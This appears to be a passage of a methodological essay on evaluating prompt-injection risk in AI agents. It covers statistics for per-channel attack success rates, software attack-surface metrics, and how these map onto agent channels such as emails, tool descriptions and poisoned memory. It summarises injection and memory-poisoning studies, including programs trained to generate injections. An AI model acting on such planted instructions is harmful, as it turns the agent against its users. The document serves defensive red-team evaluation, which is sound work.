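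In 91% of such evaluations, the highest measured rate exceeds the true rate of 10%, and in almost half it is 16% or more. The overestimate grows with the number of channels and shrinks with the number of cases per channel. Twelve channels with 50 cases each give an expected maximum of about 17%, and five channels with 200 cases each give about 12.5%.

The overestimate is largest when the channels are about equally vulnerable, because the highest measured rate is then largely a matter of chance. For a model like Gemini-3-Flash, whose two rates in Sakib and colleagues' test were far apart, the same channel would have the higher rate in almost every repeat of the test, and the overestimate would be negligible.

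Channels with very few cases are the most likely to have the highest measured success rate by chance. If the true rate is 10%, a channel with four cases has a 34% chance of at least one success, which gives a measured rate of 25% or more. With 50 cases, a measured rate above 25% would occur in about one in a thousand evaluations. An evaluator who takes the highest rate from a table containing both sample sizes will often select a channel with few cases.

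### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width, and four successes in four cases would imply a true rate of exactly 100%. Exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals avoid this by including every true rate that could reasonably have produced the result.

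LivePI's repository links had four successes in four cases. If the true success rate is p, the probability of that result is p^4. Setting p^4 = 0.025 gives p = 39.8%, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval, so any true rate from about 40% to 100% is compatible with the data.

Four of the five models each had no successful attacks in 50 cases on Gist. If a model's true attack success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^50. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.8% on p.

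These intervals can be too wide to show which channel is weakest. The attack success rate against GLM-5 was 100% on repository links (4 of 4 cases) and 50% on local documents (25 of 50), but the interval for local documents runs from 36% to 64% and overlaps the one for repository links. Both intervals also assume that cases are independent, and the four repository cases may not be, because they all used the same technique.

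### Every channel below a limit, or some channel above it

Evaluators often test channels against a limit, such as a 5% attack success rate. Whether they need to correct for testing several channels depends on what they want to claim.

The evaluator can claim that every tested channel is below 5% only if each one passes its own test at the usual 5% error level, but no correction for multiple testing is needed. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. *Familial inference* (2022) credits Berger's 1982 paper with introducing the method as the intersection-union test.

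If the claim is false, at least one channel has a true rate of 5% or more. The evaluator makes the false claim only if that channel passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other channels to pass too cannot raise this probability. This limit holds even if the results on different channels are related, as they are when the evaluator reuses the same scenarios.

Berger also showed that the error can come arbitrarily close to 5% when one channel is exactly at the limit and the others are very safe. If several channels fail the standard, the risk is much lower. As *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out, two independent tests would both pass wrongly with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

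The same reasoning gives an upper bound for the worst-channel rate. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound for each channel and takes the highest. The bound for the truly worst channel is at or above that channel's true rate 95% of the time, and the highest bound is at least as high as that one. If five channels each had no successes in 50 independent cases, the upper bound for the worst of them would be 5.8%, the same as for a single channel.

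To claim that some channel is above the limit, the evaluator needs to correct for the number of channels, because each extra channel adds another chance of a false alarm. If five channels all sit exactly at the limit and each independent test has a 5% error rate, at least one test gives a false alarm 22.6% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of channels, as *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) does for claims of this kind. With five channels, each test then has a 1% error rate.

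Suppose an evaluator tests 50 cases per channel against a limit of 10%. A single channel with a true rate of 10% will produce 10 or more successes 2.5% of the time, so that result looks like good evidence that the rate is higher. But if five independent channels all have a true rate of 10%, at least one of them will produce 10 or more successes 11.7% of the time. After correcting for testing five channels, the evaluator needs at least 11 successes on a channel, instead of 10, to conclude that its rate exceeds the limit.

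The correction is unnecessary for a channel that the evaluator named before seeing any results. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) distinguishes a claim about one particular hypothesis from a claim that at least one of several is true. A developer can test tool descriptions at the full 5% level if they suspected that channel from the start, but not if they noticed it only because it had the highest rate.

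### How many cases each channel needs

If no attack succeeds in n independent cases, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below a limit L once (1 − L)^n is 0.05 or less. For a limit of 5%, that takes 59 cases, because 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299. If the evaluator decides in advance to tolerate one success, the required number of cases rises by more than half.

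| Claim at 95% confidence | No successes | At most one success |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 cases | 46 cases |
| Rate below 5% | 59 cases | 93 cases |
| Rate below 1% | 299 cases | 473 cases |

By Berger's argument, these numbers apply to each channel, however many channels there are. Five channels need 295 cases in total for a limit of 5% and 1,495 for a limit of 1%. If each case allows three attempts, the 1% limit requires 4,485 runs of the agent, and the claim is then about success within three attempts.

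The smallest sample can be a poor choice because it fails many safe models. A model with a true rate of 1% on every channel, well below the 5% limit, has a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a successful attack. Its chance of doing so on all five independent channels is only about 5%. With 299 cases per channel, the evaluator can allow up to eight successes on each and still claim a rate below 5%. The same model then passes all five channels about 98% of the time, which gives developers their own reason to pay for larger tests.

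### When many attacks are really one

All of these sample sizes are valid only if the cases are independent. Attacks that share a payload, or use the same trick in slightly different words, tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them may provide little more information than one.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write injections by trial and error. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of 560 practice scenarios and collected 7,132 successful payloads. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-4B separately on each collection, and attacked each retrained version with three methods not used in the training. The highest of the three success rates was 47.5% after training on PISmith's collection and 27.5% after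 training on RL-Hammer's.

They suspect that the programs kept reusing a few strategies. To check, they extracted the strategies from each collection of attacks and had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. As the collections against Qwen3-4B grew, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own program, which is rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60. These scores are good evidence of repetition, but they don't prove that repetition caused the weaker defence.

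The comparison between 47.5% and 27.5% is also less certain than it looks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that these rates represent 19 and 11 of 40 scenarios, which the team chose because simple attacks had already worked in them on the unprotected model. If we treat the two results as separate samples, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.1. Each figure is also the highest of three noisy rates. If all three attacks had a true rate of 25%, the highest of three independent measurements on 40 cases would average about 31%. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, including this one, but the gaps in the other two were only 2.5 and 5 points.

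Removing exact copies does not solve the problem. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met a variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed only attacks with identical text for the same model and scenario. When they grouped the remaining successes by similarity, the largest group had 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, which had worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

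The interval for scenarios with tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is very narrow because there were so many attempts, but that narrowness is justified only if the attempts are independent. A few skilled participants were responsible for a large share of the successes, so a different group of competitors could easily have produced a rate well outside the interval.

A cluster is a group of cases whose results are likely to move together. If n cases fall into clusters of m cases each, and the correlation between two cases in the same cluster is ρ, then a standard formula from survey statistics gives

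effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

LivePI's 50 Gist cases applied each of ten techniques to five goals. If we treat each technique as a cluster and assume ρ = 0.5, the 50 cases count as about 17 independent ones, and the upper bound for zero successes rises from 5.8% to about 16%. If all five cases with the same technique always have the same result, there are ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. If the four repository-link cases always succeed or fail together, they count as one observation, and the lower bound falls from 39.8% to 2.5%.

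Repetition also makes weak attacks a bigger problem. Running thousands of versions of one trick can make a test look thorough even though it leaves other tricks untried, and one of those may be the best attack on the channel.

### Designing the test to limit both errors

Before testing, evaluators can control for effort by setting the same budget for every channel. The budget should cover the number of attempts, the rounds of revision, the model that writes the payloads, and the feedback it receives. For finding the worst case, letting the same search adapt its payloads to each channel is fairer than reusing a payload written for tool outputs everywhere. Publishing the rate at several values of k, such as 1, 3 and 10, lets readers see whether the worst channel changes and whether the rate is still rising.

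The evaluator should also develop attacks on one set of cases and measure them on another. Trying many payloads and reporting the best result on the same scenarios overstates that payload's success rate, just as picking the highest of several channels overstates that channel's rate. CAISI's team avoided this by developing its attacks on some user tasks and testing them on others.

Fresh cases also correct the overestimate from picking the worst channel. After a first round on all channels, the evaluator runs new cases on the one with the highest rate and reports only the new result. In the example with five equally vulnerable channels, the highest first-round rate averages 15.1%, while the re-test averages the true 10%. Including the first-round cases in the reported result would bring back part of the overestimate.

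The first round may not have picked the worst channel. The re-test gives an unbiased estimate of the attack success rate for the channel picked, but that channel's true rate can't exceed the worst channel's, so on average the estimate is at or below the true maximum. A claim that the model is safe therefore needs an upper bound on the rate for every channel.

For the clusters, resampling gives more realistic intervals than the formulas for independent cases:

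1. Put attacks with the same technique, template or author into one cluster.
2. Draw clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keep all the cases in each.
3. Recalculate the success rate on every channel.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of each channel's rate as its interval.

Evaluators should apply resampling to each channel's rate, not directly to the maximum of those rates. Each resample adds chance variation before the maximum is taken, so the resampled maximums tend to be higher than the measured one, which is already too high on average. It is safer to use the highest of the channels' upper bounds.

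Resampling also needs a reasonable number of clusters, and it fails when no attack has succeeded, because every resample then gives 0% too. In that case, a cautious evaluator would count each cluster as a single case. They would then need 59 different attacks on each channel to support "below 5%", however many scenarios they try each one on.

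## How software engineers measure attack surface

Larger samples and stronger attacks make each channel's success rate more accurate, but the rate doesn't measure how hard the channel is to reach or how much damage an attack through it could do. Since 2003, software engineers have measured a system's attack surface, meaning the parts through which an attacker can send data in or get data out, and have weighted those parts by factors like these.

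### Twenty kinds of opportunity in Windows

Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed the first measure of attack surface, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ), in February 2003. He listed 17 "attack vectors", features of Windows that attackers often use, and two colleagues later added three more. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing divide the 20 into communication routes, running programs, data (including user accounts) and scripting engines that can run an attacker's code.

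Howard gave each feature a weight based on his own knowledge of Windows. The RASQ is the sum of these weights over every instance on the machine. Some of the weights were:

| Feature | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|
| Open network socket | 1.0 |
| Named pipe (a link between programs) | 0.8 |
| Installed service (a background program) | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
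| Enabled user account | 0.7, plus 0.9 for an administrator and 0.9 for a guest |
| Registry key (a system setting) that anyone can change | 0.4 |

A service that runs by default with administrator rights therefore adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1, slightly more than two open sockets.

As a check, Howard and colleagues measured two systems before and after applying Microsoft's security checklists, which include disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions. The score for Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server fell by about a third, from 598.3 to 395.4, and the score for Windows 2000 fell by about a tenth, from 342.2 to 305.1. They note that Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server, did not affect machines locked down in this way.

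The score was less successful at comparing the two systems. Locked-down NT 4.0 scored 395.4 and default Windows 2000 scored only 342.2, yet locked-down NT 4.0 was not infected by Code Red, while many Windows 2000 machines were. Some of their owners did not know that the web server was running by default. The worm needed one particular feature, but the total also counted many features that it did not use.

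Howard and colleagues warned against relying on the total and thought it more meaningful to compare systems one class of feature at a time, because a sum of sockets, accounts and registry keys mixes different units. With Howard's weights, for example, a system with 20 sockets and no web handlers (web server components that process requests) scores 20, and so does a system with 20 web handlers and no sockets. An administrator would have to do completely different work to defend each system.

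As in a weighted average, an improvement in one feature can offset a decline in another. If an administrator closed ten sockets but left 30 more registry keys unprotected, the score would rise by only 2. Whether the machine is actually less secure depends on what the keys control.

Adding separate contributions also misses combinations of features. A socket opened by a service with administrator rights is more dangerous than one opened by an ordinary service, but the RASQ gives both sockets the same weight. Howard gave named pipes a weight of 0.8 because attackers generally can't reach them over the internet, so that weight combines the risk from local attackers with the risk from remote ones. Howard and colleagues suggest calculating separate attack surfaces for local and remote threats instead.

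They also cautioned that a score describes one configuration, which the owner can change by turning features on. They considered it a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux this way, because the list of features and the likely attackers would differ.

### Ways in, ways out and the effort of using them

Howard's method needed an expert to choose the features and their weights. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes a trial of the method on four versions of Linux. Manadhata and Wing identified 14 kinds of feature from public vulnerability bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they gave every kind the same weight.

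Their next method started from the program's code instead of its history of attacks. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, count three kinds of resource:

- functions in the code (they call them "methods") that receive data from outside, called entry points, or send data out, called exit points;
- communication channels, such as network sockets;
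- untrusted data items, which are files and other stored data that both the program and an attacker can use.

A function is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system, and an indirect one if it gets the data from another entry point. In a web server, the function that receives a user's login details is a direct entry point. If it passes them to another function that checks the password, that function is an indirect entry point. Similarly, a function is a direct exit point if it sends data outside the system, and an indirect one if it sends the data to another exit point.

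Engineers then weight each resource by its damage potential-effort ratio. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the resource, and effort is the work of gaining the access rights to use it. A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. Effort depends on who is allowed to call the function.

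To measure the attack surfaces of two mail servers, Manadhata and colleagues gave root, the Unix account with full control of the system, a privilege value of 5 and an ordinary user a value of 3. They set effort at 1 for a function available without logging in, 3 for one that requires a login and 4 for one that requires an administrator's account. The ratio of privilege to effort is 5/1 = 5 for a root function that anyone can call and 5/3, or about 1.7, for one that requires a login.

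Adding the ratios separately for each kind of resource gives the measurement:

attack surface = (sum over functions, sum over communication channels, sum over data items)

The three sums stay separate, so anyone choosing between two programs has to decide which kind of resource poses the greatest risk in their setting and compare the programs on that kind.

### Two mail servers and two file servers

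The mail servers were Cyrus and Courier, each with about 33,000 to 34,000 lines of relevant code. All of Cyrus's functions run under a special account that can read every user's email, which Manadhata and colleagues valued at 4, between an ordinary user and root. Their counts give this score for Cyrus's functions:

| Who can call the function | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
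| Anyone, without logging in | 40 | 4/1 | 160.0 |
| An anonymous user | 35 | 4/1 | 140.0 |
| A logged-in user | 35 | 4/3 | 46.7 |
| An administrator | 37 | 4/4 | 37.0 |
| Total | 147 | | 383.7 |

About half of the entry and exit points need no real login, and they account for 78% of the score.

For Courier, the same calculation is 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 473.67. The 2007 report prints this formula but gives the answer as 522.00. It also gives 312.99 for ProFTPD, one of two file-transfer servers in the study, although its tables lead to 322.00. Neither error changes a ranking. With the corrected totals, the four measurements are:

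| | Functions | Communication channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 473.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.67 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (files) | 322.00 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Cyrus has the smaller attack surface in functions and data, while Courier has the smaller one in communication channels. Manadhata and colleagues recommend Cyrus to someone worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine, and Courier to someone worried about the number of open channels.

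Adding up each row would hide this choice. Courier would score 548.05 and Cyrus 453.42, and their difference of one communication channel would account for about 1% of the gap. Functions would make up most of the total only because programs have hundreds of them and just a few open channels.

The function scores also depend on how programmers organise their code. Manadhata and colleagues counted a function as a direct entry point if it calls one of a fixed list of standard input routines. They had no tool that could trace data between functions, so they found only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and did not look for any in the file servers. A programmer could therefore lower a file server's score by sending all its input through one shared function, even though outsiders could still reach the same code.

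### What a sum leaves out

An attack surface score never falls when a program gains a resource, however safe, whereas an average falls when an evaluator adds harmless cases. A sum and an average can also rank programs in opposite orders. Courier would look safer than Cyrus by the average ratio of its functions (2.07 against 2.61), but Cyrus would look safer by the sum. Courier's average is low because 142 of its entry and exit points have a ratio of only 1.

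The sum has some theoretical support, but only for certain pairs of systems. Manadhata and Wing define one attack surface as larger than another if it contains all the same resources and at least one more. They prove that, all else equal, the system with the larger surface is open to every potential attack on the other system and some additional ones. A second theorem covers two systems with the same resources. If some resources do more damage or take less effort to use in one system, and none do less damage or take more effort, that system is open to every potential attack on the other.

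These conditions resemble dominance between two channel profiles, where one model is no worse than the other on any channel. They fit successive versions of one program, such as a new release that only adds functions, but not Cyrus and Courier, which are separate programs with different code. Comparing those two requires using the metric's numerical weights to balance one program's functions against the other's, and the theorems don't show that the weights are right.

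Manadhata and Wing also assume that every resource is exploitable. They start from the usual formula for risk, which sums, over all resources, the probability of a successful attack times its consequence. The damage potential-effort ratio represents the consequence. They have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, so they set all of them to 1. The metric therefore omits the quantity that an attack success rate estimates.

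They call this assumption conservative, and it is for avoiding understating one system's risk, but it can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose one program has a function with a ratio of 5 and a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and another has a function with a ratio of 1 and a 50% chance. The expected contributions are 0.05 and 0.5, so the second program is riskier. With both probabilities set to 1, the contributions are 5 and 1, and the first program looks riskier.

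Manadhata and Wing give an example in which their own metric's ranking seems wrong. System A has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1. System B has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. A has the larger score, although most people would consider B less secure. They say the metric is only for comparing similar systems, where they don't expect a resource as extreme as B's entry point.

But the weights also help limit how extreme the results can be. For the four servers' functions, the ratio ranges from 1 to 5, so the most dangerous function counts at most five times as much as the least dangerous. If unauthenticated access to a root function is a hundred times as dangerous as a logged-in user's access to an ordinary one, the weights understate the difference.

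### Changing only the weights

Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers are subjective, and tested how much they matter. They kept the order of the privilege levels and of the access levels but changed the gap between one level and the next from 1 to 20. The entry and exit points stayed the same. The last two rows of this table are examples from their test:

| | Gap between privilege levels | Gap between access levels | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
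|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 2 | 322.0 | 392.3 |
| First variant | 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| Second variant | 17 | 6 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 |

Although the programs are the same in each case, Wu-FTPD has the larger attack surface with the original weights and the first variant, and ProFTPD has the larger one with the second variant.

The reversal comes mainly from the middle privilege level, a special account that runs 39 of ProFTPD's entry and exit points. That account's value rises from 5 in the first variant to 20 in the second. Wu-FTPD has 69 entry and exit points that run as an ordinary user, a level whose value stays at 3. Root's value rises from 7 to 37, which adds more to Wu-FTPD's score because more of its root functions are available without a login, but not enough to keep Wu-FTPD ahead.

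Wu-FTPD scored higher than ProFTPD with a privilege gap of 1 or 2, and lower with a gap of 15 to 20, whatever the access values. For gaps in between, the ranking depended on the access values. The mail servers' ranking was less sensitive, with Courier scoring higher than Cyrus for almost every combination of gaps because it has many more entry and exit points.

Manadhata and colleagues advise users to choose a medium privilege gap and a medium or high access gap, so that both factors can affect the result. This advice doesn't show which values are accurate, and in the range it recommends, the ranking of the two file servers depends most on the gaps users choose. The original weights don't follow the advice, since their privilege gap of 1 is at the bottom of the low range.

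A privilege that lets an attacker do three times as much damage as another is supposed to get three times the value. The original weights therefore imply that root can do 5/3 times as much damage as an ordinary user, while the second variant implies about 12 times as much. Manadhata's team provides no measurement of damage that favours either figure.

A ranking can depend on the weights chosen, so a developer could publish the range of weights over which it holds. The 2007 data support both "Courier has the larger surface for nearly all the weights tested" and "Wu-FTPD has the larger surface with our weights", but the first is a much stronger finding.

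### Evidence for the metric

Manadhata and colleagues tested the parts of their method in two ways, one of which was a survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators, 15 of whom worked at universities. Nineteen agreed that functions belong in the attack surface, 19 agreed about communication channels, and 17 agreed about data. Fourteen accepted the damage potential-effort ratio as an indicator of how likely attackers are to use a resource, four disagreed, and two were neutral.

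The administrators were less sure how to estimate damage for channels and data items. Only nine agreed that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential, and nine agreed that a data item's type does. Some who disagreed argued that the damage depends on the function that processes the incoming data, so one type of connection is as attractive as another. In response, the team suggested giving all channels and data items the same damage potential.

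In the survey, the method's structure seemed reasonable to people who might use it. Their answers can't support the numerical values, because people can agree that root access is more harmful than ordinary access without knowing whether its value should be 5, 7 or 37.

For the second test, the team examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many bulletins covered several vulnerabilities or gave different ratings for different versions of Windows, so the 110 bulletins produced 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a function, 170 a communication channel and 108 a data item.

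A regression then related the attributes of these resources to Microsoft's severity ratings, which run from low to critical. Each extra point of privilege multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6, and each extra point on the access scale multiplied them by about 0.56. Both effects were in the expected direction and statistically significant, although observations from the same bulletin are unlikely to be independent.

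This is better evidence than the survey because it comes from real vulnerabilities. But Microsoft based its ratings on the likely impact and the difficulty of exploitation, which are close to damage potential and effort. The regression therefore shows that the attributes are consistent with other experts' judgements of severity. It doesn't show that attackers use high-ratio resources more often, or that a program with a higher total suffers more attacks.

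The 2007 report acknowledges that the team had not validated the final scores and planned to compare them with real attacks later. Meanwhile, it offers anecdotes, including one about the Sasser worm, which used an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm did not affect Windows Server 2003, which limited that interface to local administrators. This is a good argument for restricting access to an exposed interface, but it doesn't test a score that adds up hundreds of interfaces.

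Manadhata and Wing published the metric's journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric*, in May 2011. Their book chapter from the same year describes an additional study of security patches in open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD. Most of the patches lowered the program's attack surface measurement. Manadhata and Wing had expected this because a patch removes a vulnerability and so reduces risk.

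This study does test the final measurement, but only before and after a change to one program. Agreement there is weak evidence that the metric can rank two different programs. The expectation is also in tension with the metric's intended independence from a program's vulnerabilities. If a patch corrects a faulty length check inside a function but leaves the function's privilege and access rights unchanged, the program becomes safer, but its score may not change.

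Manadhata and Wing also worked with SAP to measure three versions of one of its large business programs, and the results matched the versions' perceived security. The Windows scores had also matched the reputations of different Windows versions. This agreement is reassuring, but the people who set the weights usually know the reputations too, which may influence the weights they choose.

### Between the sum and the maximum

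Heumann, Keller and Türpe (2010), in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, tried another way of combining the parts. They wanted a measure testers could use without the source code. They describe a web application by 22 numbers, covering features such as file uploads, scripts, cookies and content from other sites. As in the earlier metrics, the weights are their own estimates of importance, and they say future versions should use empirically tested ones.

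They combine the 22 numbers with the Euclidean norm, the formula for the length of a vector:

score = √(x(1)² + x(2)² + … + x(22)²)

When no component is negative, this score lies between the largest component and the sum of the components. It is at least the largest component because that component's square is one of the terms under the root, and at most the sum because squaring the sum gives the same squares plus nonnegative products of different components.

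The published vectors show that the three measures can differ widely. Two of the applications are simple websites, the next three are document managers, and last.fm is a social network for music.

| | Largest component | Euclidean norm | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| gaos.org | 8 | 14.63 | 40 |
| testlab.sit.fraunhofer.de | 10 | 16.83 | 41.5 |
| BSCW and cFolders (identical scores) | 10 | 16.98 | 44.5 |
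| Livelink | 10 | 21.34 | 63.5 |
| last.fm | 25 | 35.74 | 103 |

The norm and the sum rank these applications in the same order, while the maximum gives four of them the same score. The norm squares each component, which gives large components extra influence. Cookies account for 24% of last.fm's sum but 49% of its sum of squares.

Using the norm would also reverse the ranking in Manadhata and Wing's example. The system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 would score √1000, or about 32, while the system with one entry point of ratio 999 would score 999. Most people would find that order more sensible. The smaller components still count toward the norm, so two systems with the same largest weakness can get different scores.

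But the norm doesn't correspond to any attacker, whereas a weighted mean corresponds to one who picks channels at random. The norm is a compromise between adding the components and taking their maximum, and squaring is only one way to set the balance. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the features. Splitting a component of 10 into two of 5 leaves the sum at 10 but lowers the norm to 7.1 and the maximum to 5.

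Some features also overlap. Heumann and colleagues point out that a cookie from another site implies a connection to that site, and the metric counts both. One banner advertisement on last.fm opened many outside connections and raised the site's score, so the same application could score differently with another advertisement.

Heumann and colleagues describe the norm as a lossy compression, because different vectors can have similar norms. The mostly static testlab site scored 16.83, nearly the same as the document managers BSCW and cFolders. The site got much of its score from scripts and Flash-style content, while the document managers got much of theirs from file uploads and user accounts. Heumann and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors for any detailed analysis. They add that the weights may matter less than they had thought if people mainly compare vectors.

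### Surfaces inferred from crashes

All of these metrics require someone to decide which parts of a system an outsider can reach. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues automated that step for Windows 8 in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015). When a program crashes, the computer can record a stack trace, which lists the functions active at that moment. If code appears in a crash caused by users' activity, users must be able to reach it, so the team counted it as part of the attack surface. They excluded crashes caused by faulty hardware.

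Their traces came from ordinary programs, from the core of the operating system (the kernel) and from fuzzing, in which testers deliberately send a program malformed data. They then checked how many of the known vulnerabilities lay in binaries, or compiled program files, that appeared in the traces:

| Source of the crashes | Share of all binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 40.2% | 66.7% |
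| Kernel | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Fuzzing | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary programs and kernel together | 48.4% | 94.6% |

Just under half of the binaries contained nearly all the known vulnerabilities. That works out to about 19 times as many vulnerabilities per binary on the inferred surface as off it. (One of the published shares must be slightly wrong, since 40.2% and 7.1% can't combine to more than 47.3%, but this hardly affects the result.)

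This comparison with real vulnerabilities is more direct than anything in the 2007 report. But it may make the method look better than it is, because testers could be more likely to find vulnerabilities in code that crashes often. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known vulnerabilities may bias the test towards code already known to be vulnerable. They also had no complete map of the real attack surface to compare with theirs.

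The crash method mainly identifies which code is on the attack surface, without weighting it by damage or effort. This is enough for security reviewers to decide where to start, but it is much less useful for comparing the safety of two programs, because a program with more users will produce more crash reports and may appear to have a larger surface.

Theisen and colleagues also tried using the inferred surface to improve a statistical model that predicts which binaries contain vulnerabilities. Restricting the model to binaries on the surface raised the share of vulnerable binaries it found from 7% to 10%. With or without the restriction, about half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable. Knowing that outsiders can reach some code is therefore far from enough to show that the code has a flaw.

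### Surfaces that attackers have used

Another approach measures only the part of the attack surface that attackers have already used. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes a proposal by Nayak and colleagues to measure this part, called the exercised attack surface. The measure uses a record of what attackers did instead of an expert's guess about which resources they prefer.

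Nayak and colleagues also observed that reducing the attack surface doesn't always improve security. Uninstalling a security program can shrink the surface by removing code an attacker could have used, but it also removes the protection. A sum of positive weights can't reflect this, because every resource in it counts against the system.

Pendleton and colleagues consider the exercised surface useful for analysing past incidents but warn that it may not predict future ones, since attackers may turn to parts they have not yet used. Attackers may have avoided a part because it is hard to attack, or only because an easier one was available. In the second case, fixing the easier part could lead them to attack the one they had avoided.

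## Weighting injection channels by access, damage and attacker choice

Multiplying a channel's attack success rate by its damage potential-effort ratio gives one number that reflects the chance of success, the harm and the attacker's effort. Combining these numbers across channels is harder, because attackers choose which channel to use.

### From software resources to injection channels

Most parts of Manadhata and colleagues' method have a counterpart in an agent:

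| In software | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Direct entry point | Tool output, retrieved document or tool description |
| Indirect entry point | Memory that the harness writes after the agent reads a tool output |
| Untrusted data item | Shared document, or a memory store that the attacker can edit |
| Exit point | Tool call that sends an email or a payment |
| Access rights | Who can write to the channel |
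| Privilege of the function | What the agent's tools allow it to do |

Effort is easy to apply to injection channels, where it means the work an attacker must do to gain write access. It is lowest for email, higher for a shared folder and usually highest for a tool description.

Damage is harder to assign to a channel. In software, each function runs with its own privilege, but an agent usually reads every channel into one context with one set of tools, so a payload in an email can trigger the same payment as one in a document. The channels differ more in when the agent reads them. A tool description is in the context whenever the tool is available, including in sessions where the user has given the agent access to something valuable.

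In an invented example, an evaluator rates three channels of an office assistant:

| | Effort | Damage | Attack success rate | Rate × damage / effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Shared document | 3 | 3 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Tool description | 5 | 5 | 60% | 0.60 |

The last column is the expected damage per unit of effort. With 30 units of effort, an attacker could send 30 emails and expect 30 × 10% × 3 = 9 units of damage, or poison six tool descriptions and expect 18. This assumes that the attacker can repeat the attack on new victims and that the damage adds up. An attacker with a single target would compare the expected damage of one attempt through each channel (0.3, 1.2 and 3.0) and decide whether it is worth the effort.

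The main difference from the software metric, which treats every resource as exploitable, is that this weighting multiplies by the attack success rate. A channel where no attack worked therefore contributes nothing, however much damage it allows. Zero is too generous if the test was small, so a cautious evaluator would use the upper confidence bound on the success rate instead.

### Memory as an indirect entry point

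Memory resembles an indirect entry point because outsiders usually reach it through another channel. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plants text in a document, web page or repository, and the assistant stores a false memory about the user. The false memory was stored up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the attack into three stages, and writing the memory is only the first, so a high writing rate does not by itself mean a high attack success rate.

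Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's instruction gets into the memory store, and they report an average success rate of 50.46% on two agent systems. An evaluator who put that number next to a tool-output rate would be comparing stored text with completed attacks.

Memory can also cause double counting. Yang and colleagues planted one payload in one tool result and recorded whether the attack succeeded in that session and in later ones. These are their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with unoptimised payloads. The last column is the share of later sessions attacked multiplied by 7.6, the average number of later sessions per run.

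| Memory system | Success in the first session | At least one later success | Later successes per payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 45.7% | 1.60 |
| Memora | 23.1% | 38.7% | 1.55 |
| Letta | 24.2% | 16.7% | 1.17 |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 0.60 |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 24.7% | 0.59 |

If an evaluator listed tool outputs and memory as separate channels for A-MEM, the success rates would be 25.3% and 45.7%. Adding them to get 71.0% would count a run twice whenever the payload worked both immediately and later, so the share of runs with any success could be as low as 45.7%. Both rates also depend on access to the same tool result, so blocking that result would bring both to zero.

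A better approach is to list each place where the attacker can write and treat memory as prolonging the attack. Whether to count later successes every time or only once depends on the harm. Each forwarded invoice is a new loss, but an attacker needs to steal a password only once. Letta is about twice as bad as Graphiti if every success counts, but better if repeated successes count once. Memory should have its own row only for an attacker who can edit the store directly.

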